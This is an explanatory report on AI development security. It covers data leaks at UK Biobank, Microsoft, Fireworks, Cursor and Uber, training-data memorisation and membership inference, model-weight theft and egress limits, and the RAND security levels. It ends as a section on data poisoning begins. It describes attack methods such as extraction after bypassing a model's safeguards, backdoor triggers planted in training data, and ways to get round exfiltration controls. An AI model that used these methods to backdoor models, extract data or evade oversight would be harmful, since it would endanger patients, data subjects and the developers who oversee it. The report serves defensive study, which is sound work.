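UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million British volunteers, has had trouble with downloaded copies of its data. From 2012 it let approved researchers download records without names or addresses, on condition that they delete the copies when their project ended. It made a controlled cloud platform the default only in mid-2024. In June 2026 a UK Biobank oversight committee recommended confirming and auditing the deletion of the older downloads (UK Biobank, 2026). The data is used for all kinds of health research, not only AI, but a team training a model on it would face the same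 problem.

The committee was investigating a more recent leak. In April 2026 UK Biobank learned that participants' records were for sale on a Chinese consumer marketplace. A postgraduate who was not registered on the research project was behind one listing and had used a colleague's login. A temporary employee was behind another and had used a registered researcher's account. The platform restricted downloads of participants' records but let researchers take out their results, and nobody checked whether those results contained records. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. It closed the platform until it could check what researchers take out.

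Such a check would be awkward in the hospital because engineers also have to take finished models out of the training area, and a reviewer cannot read a model's parameters the way they could read a table.

Notebooks leak data because they save results next to the code. If an engineer displays the first ten rows of a patient table, then saves and publishes the notebook, those ten patients' records are published with it. In March 2026 UK Biobank confirmed that researchers had sometimes posted participants' data by accident when sharing code. One data set held diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* told participants that there was no evidence of anyone being unwillingly identified. That is some reassurance, but someone who recognised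 a neighbour from their hospital dates and told no one would leave no evidence.

Deleting the rows later may not help, because code repositories keep earlier versions of each file. UK Biobank therefore scans the full history of every file for participants' ID numbers, then has an AI system judge whether real data is exposed. Since 30 April 2026, UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run a checking tool before posting code on GitHub. The same kind of search can find passwords and access keys that programmers have left in code. Logs can also leak data, because a program that stops at a damaged record may print the record in an error message, in a log that more people can open than the data itself.

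Storage links are risky when they grant more access than their creators intended. In 2020 AI researchers at Microsoft published image-recognition models with a download link that gave access to the whole storage account. The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023 and described the exposed files in *38TB of Data Accidentally Exposed by Microsoft AI Researchers* (2023). They included passwords, private keys, more than 30,000 internal messages and backups of two employees' computers. Anyone with the link could also change files, so an attacker could have tampered with the models that others were downloading. The link was set to work until 2051, but Microsoft cancelled it two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed.

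Labelling can send data to people the developer has never met. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that contract workers in Venezuela had posted to online groups pictures taken by test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet. The workers had to see the pictures to label them, so encrypting the storage would not have prevented this. Outside attackers can also steal data from a labelling or data firm, as in the breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data.

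### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI, a Californian company, runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the intruder reached secrets (keys and passwords that let one program log in to another) that a small number of customers had stored for model evaluation jobs. When Fireworks published its first notice three days after the discovery, it had found no sign that account or model data had leaked.

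The second breach came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Criminals attacked the provider on 23 October, and the next day they used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program there. This "led to additional customer data impact", according to a Fireworks notice updated on 9 November and quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks detected the intrusion on the day it happened, but only after the attackers had taken the data.

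The losses included billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". It is less clear which data was stolen in each breach. A Bloomberg report, reprinted by Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), attributes these losses to the first breach. It also cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the second involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Greig also lists datasets among what the hackers accessed.

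*Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Fireworks found no effect on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products. These products do not retain customers' data by default, 杨 notes, so an intruder would find little to copy. After the breaches, Fireworks suspended self-service uploads and downloads of training datasets and moved some training jobs to an isolated area.

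The thieves may not have come for the datasets. Fireworks linked the early October attack to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models, a business known as LLMjacking. It did not say who was behind the second attack. Greig reports that Google's researchers have seen such groups run up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in a day. Attackers who want a team's computers can therefore take its data too, even if the team considers that data too dull to steal.

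#### Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run models in its product and to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customers' data might be involved after all, and on 8 November it confirmed the final dataset, which contained real chat transcripts.

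Fewer than 1 per cent of Notion workspaces were affected. For the vast majority, the transcripts were not labelled with who wrote them or where. But people put names and passwords into chats, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted. Deleting the data on 4 November was sensible, but it had no effect on a copy made in October. The transcripts had been used for a live feature and, as far as Notion's account shows, not to train a model. The case shows how live data can leak when attackers break into a supplier's development machines.

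#### Cursor and Uber

Training data played a larger part in the breach at Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy data from the two companies' shared storage. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the storage held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had permission to use for training. The records came from fewer than 0.05 per cent of the users who had not switched on Cursor's privacy mode.

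A few of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed. With these, the attacker got into business software that Cursor used, then into archived source code, support emails and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place a malicious copy of another company's coding extension where Cursor's users would download it. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

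The key could only read the shared storage, so Cursor had been fairly careful by the usual standards. This did not help, because the stored data contained other keys with broader permissions. Cursor has since restricted, where possible, which networks its suppliers' credentials work from.

An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driving-licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts, according to David (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach*. *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that Uber's investigation established this on 13 October. Early notices in three states covered about 7,870 people. The total later passed 149,000, according to Lilly (2026) in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*.

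### What a checkpoint can give away

The "incomplete models" on Fireworks' list may also expose data, because a model can memorise particular training examples, storing them in a form that someone can recover. Training encourages memorisation to some extent, since storing an unusual example may be the easiest way to reduce the error on it.

Researchers measure extraction by giving a language model the start of a passage from its training data, often 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Models choose their words partly at random, so one attempt can miss a passage that the model has stored. *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2025) allows for this. If p is the probability of producing the passage in one attempt, the probability of producing it at least once in n attempts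 is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that one attempt reproduces a passage, is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95 per cent. The operator of a public service might notice someone making 300 attempts at every passage, but a thief with the checkpoint can make them in private or calculate p directly.

Some models have memorised a great deal of their training text. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested open models on books in 2025 and found that Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing 50-token excerpts from 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. The share was 4.4 per cent for an earlier model of similar size, and most of the other books they tested were much harder to extract. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, reports recovering 95.8 per cent of the same novel, nearly word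 for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass its safeguards.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that language models produced a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A famous novel is therefore close to the worst case, because quotations and whole copies of it are all over the internet, while a radiologist's report usually appears once. Removing duplicates is one of the easiest protections, but duplicates in hospital data are not always identical files. A patient in intensive care may have an X-ray every morning for a month, so the sickest patients could be the most exposed.

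Larger models also memorize more. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues compared models of one family and found that making a model ten times larger raised the share of tested passages they could extract by about 19 percentage points. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure held for the hospital's pneumonia classifier and the classifier had 25 million parameters, it could store about 11 megabytes. Spread over a million X-rays, that is about 90 bits each, far too little for a picture. But 11 megabytes could also hold about 220 small uncompressed images, so the low average does not rule out that the classifier has stored a few patients' X-rays.

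The pneumonia model outputs a probability, not an X-ray, but its parameters can still contain X-rays it was trained on. In 2022, Haim, Vardi and colleagues reconstructed recognisable training pictures from the parameters of a simple image classifier, though they had trained it on only 500 small photographs. No comparable method is known to work on a classifier trained on a million images. A language model that the hospital fine-tunes on its reports is a greater risk, because such a model normally outputs the same kind of text it was trained on.

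#### Finding out who was in the data

The teams in the Czech bank contest were attempting membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. A model tends to make smaller errors on examples it has seen, but some records are easy for any model. In stronger attacks, the attacker therefore trains imitation models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's error on that record is closer to the target model's.

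Accuracy over all records is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 people's X-rays, 1,000 of which were in the training data. The figures for the two attacks are invented.

| | Cautious attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members found | 5% | 25% |
| Share of non-members wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 10% |
| Members flagged | 50 | 250 |
| Non-members flagged | 9 | 900 |
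| Chance that a flagged person was a member | 85% | 22% |

The broad attack finds five times as many members as the cautious one, but most of the people it flags are not members. The cautious attack flags only 59 people and is usually right about them, which is worse for those people. Researchers therefore report how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few others.

The attacks have been rather weak against large language models. In 2025, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried the strong method, which requires training many imitation models, on models of up to one billion parameters. It worked, but in realistic conditions its AUROC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. Fine-tuned language models are more exposed. Fu, Wang and colleagues reported an AUROC of about 0.9 against them in 2024. A small fine-tuning set leaves the model more capacity per example, and developers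 often train on it several times, which has much the same effect as duplicating every record.

Training on more data with fewer passes over it lowers the risk. Differential privacy does too. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, in 2025 and found no detectable memorisation using the 50-token test. Removing personal details before training also helps, but Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in 2025 that when they removed some people's details and retrained, the new model leaked other people's details that had not leaked before. Adding personal details could increase memorisation of other people's details by up to about 7.5 times. A test on one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the next, and the checkpoint a thief has taken may not be the one that was tested.

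### When the law treats a model as personal data

If a model contains personal data, European data protection law applies to the model as well as to the data set. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not necessarily anonymous, and that regulators have to decide case by case whether it is. The Board adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator.

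A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Developers should document how they chose and reduced the data, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and extraction. The Board did not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant", so an AUROC of 0.6 does not by itself determine whether a model is anonymous.

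The Hamburg regulator argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because it holds only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. The extraction results count against this argument. A compressed file doesn't contain readable sentences either, but the person concerned is still exposed if someone can recover them.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people. The case was about written comments sent to a consultancy, but its reasoning suggests that the same model checkpoint could be personal data for the hospital, which has the archive, and not for a clinic abroad. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a test of this kind into the GDPR, which the Board opposed in February 2026.

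In copyright cases, courts have also disagreed about whether a model contains a copy of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models counted as reproductions. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, since it did not store the pictures used to train it. The courts applied different laws to different models, but both decisions depended on what the model had retained.

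The hospital's duties after a theft depend on whether the stolen checkpoint contains personal data. If it does, the hospital normally has 72 hours to notify its regulator, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the checkpoint is anonymous, the hospital has lost a valuable file but no patient's data. The hospital would be unwise to leave testing for memorisation until the 72 hours are running.

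### Are these ordinary cloud mistakes?

Most of these incidents began in familiar ways, with a borrowed login, a stolen key or a link that granted too much access. A sceptic could reasonably argue that companies have been losing data like this for as long as they have rented storage, and that AI adds only publicity. Nobody has a complete count of such leaks, so the objection has to be tested case by case, by asking what a team with no model to train would have lost through the same mistake.

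The Microsoft and UK Biobank cases both support the objection. Microsoft's leak would have done about as much damage if AI had not been involved, because the most damaging files were backups of office computers, and any team that published large files could have made the same error. UK Biobank's losses do not depend on AI either, since researchers were downloading the records for ordinary statistics.

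Cursor's case supports it less. The stolen key was an ordinary failure, but Cursor had permission to use the session records for training and had put them where an outside company could read them. An ordinary test system would have held invented sessions and passwords. Removing passwords from real sessions is difficult, because they can appear anywhere in a conversation, and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of 10,000 passwords still misses ten.

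A checkpoint can absorb customers' records during development, unlike a conventional program, so the objection fails for checkpoints. The usual tools for finding leaked data search readable files for names and numbers, and would find nothing in a file of parameters that could reproduce a patient's report. If that patient asks the hospital to erase their data, the team can delete the report from every store it knows about and still have dozens of checkpoints trained on it. To identify them, the team needs a record of the data used in each run.

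## Parameters, code and settings as intellectual property

A stolen checkpoint can be a serious loss even if nobody can recover patient records from it. For the cost of a file transfer, the thief gets the result of everything the developer spent on computing, staff and failed attempts. OWASP's premise that code, settings and parameters are typically critical intellectual property fits the largest AI companies well, but it fits a hospital with one small model less well.

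### What each asset is worth to a thief

Parameters are the finished result of training. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that a thief who has them can run and fine-tune the model at once without doing any research. The thief needs little hardware by the industry's standards. A terabyte of parameters just fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

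Source code and settings show how to reproduce the result on different data or at a larger scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that methods can be worth more than any single model because they carry over to later ones. Their example is training language models on people's ratings of answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. A thief without enough chips, data or engineers can do little with such a method except sell it to someone better equipped.

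A thief who copies the hospital group's curated data avoids the work of cleaning the images and checking their labels. The labelling instructions are worth copying too, because a few pages might record decisions that took radiologists months of argument to reach, such as whether a faint shadow behind the heart counts as pneumonia. Suppliers often hold such material, and the breach at Mercor exposed training methods as well as data.

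Records of failed experiments save a thief money. Suppose a team spends $5 million trying 50 combinations of settings at $100,000 each, and one works. A thief with the team's records can skip the other 49 and spend $100,000.

Most of these assets lose value quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a $100 million model two years later for $12.5 million, even if chips had not become cheaper.

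### The price of a copy

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite an outside estimate that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, though DeepSeek presumably used them for other work too.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Cloud companies commonly charge about 9 cents to send a gigabyte out to the internet, so sending out a copy costs about $60, roughly one ninety-thousandth of the cost of the final training run. If an intruder sends the file from the developer's own account, the developer is billed for the transfer. DeepSeek published V3's parameters, so nobody needed to steal them. For the largest secret models, copying probably costs an even smaller fraction of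 what training does, because the computing used to train the most capable models has grown about fivefold a year.

### How long a theft takes

Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, quotes a US government warning that stolen parameters "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". For a large model this is an exaggeration, and the delay gives the owner a chance to stop the theft. If a model has N parameters of b bytes each, and the connection carries r bits per second, the transfer takes

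t = 8Nb / r seconds

because a byte has eight bits. A trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second they leave in 8,000 seconds, and at 10 megabits per second in 800,000.

| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital classifier: 25 million parameters, 4 bytes each | 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds |
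| Mid-sized language model: 8 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 16 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| Very large model: 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |

Limits on outgoing traffic (egress limits) use this delay. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in.

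Any limit on outgoing data must leave room for answers to customers. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day needs about 93 megabits per second, and a lower limit would cut customers off. An intruder who took over the whole connection could remove a one-terabyte model in a day, but every customer would lose the service and somebody would notice. Hiding the theft in 1 per cent of the traffic would take 100 days. Text compresses much better than parameters do, so the operator can compress the answers and lower the limit. If the text shrank tenfold, the same theft would take 1,000 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes that the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user.

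The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would build the limit on outgoing data into hardware, so that it holds even if nobody detects the intruder. Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open question. The method also depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave. The hospital's classifier takes up less storage than a few dozen X-rays, so a limit strict enough to protect it would stop nearly all other work.

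Anthropic and OpenAI say they limit outgoing traffic. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on the systems that hold its parameters. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make theft before detection very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet. The announcement gives no rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many days a theft would take. OpenAI restricts outgoing traffic to protect its unreleased parameters, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's internal systems also deny internet connections by default. In August 2026 OpenAI was strengthening its network controls to separate riskier work from the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

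A limit works only at the sites that have one. The online essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers from Claude's availability in many regions that its parameters are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and parameters, the speaker says that parameters are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which someone can carry out of the building.

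### Copying, imitating and publishing

A rival can also imitate a model without access to its files. The rival sends the model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers, a process called distillation. This threatens the live system more than the development environment.

| | Copying the files | Imitating the answers | Publishing on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others get | The same model | A different model that behaves similarly | The same model |
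| Where it happens | The development environment, or wherever else the files are | The live system | Wherever the owner chooses |
| What the owner can do | Restrict access and outgoing traffic | Limit queries and close suspicious accounts | Set licence terms, but not recall the copies |

Egress limits do little to stop a rival from training its own model to imitate a developer's model. A rival could buy a million answers of 1,000 tokens each for $10,000, at $10 per million tokens. The answers would come to about 4 gigabytes of text, less than half a per cent of the size of a one-terabyte model, and would look like ordinary customer traffic. Developers can make the answers less useful to imitators by withholding the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

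A discovery in October 2026 suggests that this protection can fail. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Researchers at the security company Xint used the flaw to move reasoning between models, which could make it cheaper to train a rival. They did not report a theft, so there is no court case.

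Some developers publish their parameters so that anyone can download and adapt the model. Chinese companies have embraced this practice, and researchers believe it is narrowing the gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A company that publishes its parameters may still have much to protect, because it can keep its training data, code and failed experiments secret.

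### Uses of a stolen model besides competition

Someone who steals a copy of the hospital's classifier can study its weaknesses in private, testing millions of images with no query limits or logs. They can also use the parameters to calculate how each small change to an image would alter the result. They could look for a barely visible change that turns "pneumonia" into "no pneumonia", and then use it on the live system.

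Anthropic warns that stolen parameters could also give people access to its models without the safeguards it applies in use. Some of these safeguards are separate programs on the company's servers that screen questions and answers, so a thief who copies only the parameters does not get them. Models are also trained to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo that. Theft of the most capable models is therefore a danger to the public as well as a commercial loss.

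Stealing a model can also expose its training data, because models can memorise parts of it. A thief who finds a patient's report in a stolen model can use the report even if they have no interest in the model itself.

### The OpenAI forum and the Google files

Early in 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and took details of how the company designed its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, adds that the intruder is not thought to have reached training data, algorithms or customers' data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but did not tell the public because it believed the intruder was an individual without government ties and had taken no customer data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, objected that a state could have got in just as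 easily. According to the *New York Times*, OpenAI did not inform the FBI, and no prosecution is publicly known.

A theft by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, led to a trial. Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A Chinese company had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 Ding founded another. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips in training, but reports of the case do not mention model parameters.

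In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the theft would (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The trade secret counts stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities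 over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but it went on for a year at one of the world's most technically capable companies. Egress limits would not have helped, because the files were too small. The evidence ran to more than 2,000 pages, and even at 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages could be transferred in under three minutes at 10 megabits per second.

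### Trade secrets and copyright

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. An EU directive from the same year sets much the same tests. If the hospital group leaves its parameters in a folder that all its staff can open, it may lose a later case on the first condition. Confidentiality agreements, restricted access and logs therefore have a legal purpose as well as a technical one. Records of failed experiments can also qualify as trade secrets, since a competitor would pay to know what doesn't work.

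Trade secret law leaves large gaps. The US act allows others to discover a secret independently or by reverse engineering, so a developer may have to rely on its terms of service to stop rivals from imitating its model. A secret that becomes public generally loses its protection, even if the person who revealed it is imprisoned.

Copyright clearly covers source code and written labelling instructions, because people write them, but whether it covers parameters is uncertain. US law protects only works with human authors, and in 1991 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone is not enough for protection. An optimisation program, not an engineer, sets the value of every parameter. A developer could argue that people chose the data, the design and the settings. Lawyers could also compare parameters with a compiled program, which consists of numbers that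 no programmer typed, but a compiled program translates code that somebody wrote, whereas the same training code produces different parameters from different X-rays.

The EU's separate right in databases fits parameters poorly too. It protects collections whose items people can look up individually, as they can in a set of labelled X-rays, but no single number in a parameter file means anything by itself. The uncertainty also affects developers who publish their models under licences. If copyright doesn't cover parameters, such a licence may bind only those who agreed to it, not someone who gets the file from a third party. If a model contains copies of its training data, as the Munich court held about song lyrics, someone else may have rights in part of the file.

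### Security levels since 2024

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, contains the best-known scale for protecting parameters. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional criminals looking for easy targets, SL3 organised crime and insiders, SL4 the routine operations of capable states, and SL5 a state that has made the theft a top priority. The report covers 38 kinds of attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

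Laboratories have adopted the scale only partly, and with reservations. In May 2025 Anthropic applied more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to parameters. These controls mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers. The same month Anthropic amended its policy to leave sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A disorganised insider like Ding would presumably still be in scope.

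Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company dropped part of that commitment in 2026, arguing that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" to the whole industry, but does not commit the company to reaching it alone. The argument about falling behind has some force for pausing, but it is weaker for security, since a thief can take a careful company's model only if that company fails to protect it.

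SL5 is still a plan. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. They describe the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their first draft mainly covers buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare.

Laws and official codes have adopted the aim of protecting models from theft, but not the scale. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls for providers of the most advanced models to protect them against theft and unauthorised release throughout their lifecycle, according to ASIS International. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but is meant to help companies comply with the binding AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires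 large developers to publish how they secure unreleased parameters. The law counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Anthropic (2026) has proposed legislation without that condition.

In July 2026 RAND extended its scale from parameters to methods, which are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack and recommend compartmentalisation, so that few people know a whole method. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI already does this on some projects, where only approved team members may see or discuss the code. The higher levels could mean restrictions on travel and remote work, which would seriously hamper researchers who depend on exchanging ideas. RAND based its ratings on the judgement of 20 experts, not on incident counts. The experts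 considered human weaknesses a threat at every level, which fits the Google case.

### When the parameters are worth little

If one training run takes ten hours on a rented chip at $3 an hour, retraining the hospital's classifier would cost only $30. If radiologists spend two minutes checking each of 5,000 labels, at $150 an hour, the labels cost $25,000. The million X-rays are not for sale. A thief with access to the whole environment would therefore have good reason to take the X-rays and labels as well as the parameters. A competitor also could not simply sell the stolen classifier to other hospitals, because regulators would want to know how its makers had trained and tested it.

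A model that is cheap to make can still be worth stealing. A bank's fraud detector may be as small as the hospital's classifier and have no resale value, but a criminal with a copy could test payments in private until one passed.

Fine-tuned open models are a different case. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a published language model with 8 billion parameters on radiologists' reports. A common method leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, perhaps 40 million parameters at two bytes each, or 80 megabytes. Anyone can download the original model's 16 gigabytes, so only the add-on is the hospital's own work. A rival hospital with its own reports could make something similar in a few days. But the add-on was trained only on the hospital's reports, and fine-tuned models are especially prone to revealing their training data. The hospital should protect the add-on as carefully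 as the reports, even if no competitor would pay for it.

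## How poisoned training data changes a model

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data to change how a model behaves. Unlike copying the hospital group's files, it can change what the pneumonia model tells doctors. The two main forms are sabotage and backdoors. Sabotage makes the model worse on ordinary inputs, such as all X-rays or all X-rays of children. A backdoor has no effect on ordinary inputs and produces the wrong output only when the input contains a signal the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger could be a small bright mark in one corner of the X-ray.

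### Errors that nobody planned

Hospital data always contains some wrong labels, and random ones do surprisingly little harm. Let p(x) be the true probability that an image x shows pneumonia, and suppose that tired staff flip each label with probability η. The probability that the image ends up with the label "pneumonia" is then

(1 − η) p(x) + η (1 − p(x)) = η + (1 − 2η) p(x)

If η is below one half, this probability is above one half exactly when p(x) is. A model that learns the noisy labels perfectly therefore gives the same yes-or-no answers as one that learns the true labels, although it needs more training images.

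Each wrong label has far more effect if the attacker concentrates them on images that share a feature. Suppose someone adds 250 X-rays of lungs with pneumonia to the hospital's million, all with the same mark in the corner and all labelled "no pneumonia". Only 0.025 per cent of all the labels are wrong, but 100 per cent of those on marked images are. If none of the hospital's original images has the mark, there are no correctly labelled examples to counteract the poisoned ones. If 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia images also had it, they would outnumber the poisoned ones by 20 to 1.

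Accidental errors can also be concentrated in one part of the data. If a fault at one clinic saves every label as "no pneumonia" for a month, the model may learn to classify images from that clinic's scanner as healthy, which is effectively an unintentional backdoor. Unlike a software fault, an attacker can adapt the poisoned data to get past the checks that would find it.

### Where poison can enter

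| Point of entry | Who could change the data | In the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Anyone who contributes to the original collection | A technician who files X-rays in the archive |
| Transfer | Whoever controls the connection or the copying program | An intruder who alters images on their way to the project's storage |
| Storage | Anyone with write access | Someone using an engineer's stolen login |
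| Labelling | Staff and contractors who assign labels | A contractor who marks selected images as healthy |
| User feedback | Users of the live system | Someone who misuses the button for correcting the model |

An attacker can poison data at its source without breaking in. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) considers attacks by radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators, who add records as part of their jobs but have no access to a hospital's training machines or code.

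Language models are trained partly on text from the public web. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied The Pile, a popular collection of training text. In their supplement, they classify seven of its 22 parts, including web pages, code repositories and video subtitles, as vulnerable to unverified uploads. They classify Wikipedia as stable because volunteers moderate it, but acknowledge that vandalism of obscure articles may go unnoticed.

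Image collections can be just as open to poisoning. LAION-400M lists the web addresses of about 400 million pictures rather than the pictures themselves, so someone who takes over an abandoned address can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01 per cent of the collection this way, or about 40,000 pictures, would cost roughly $60.

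### The 250-document experiment

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a large language model's training data to poison it. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

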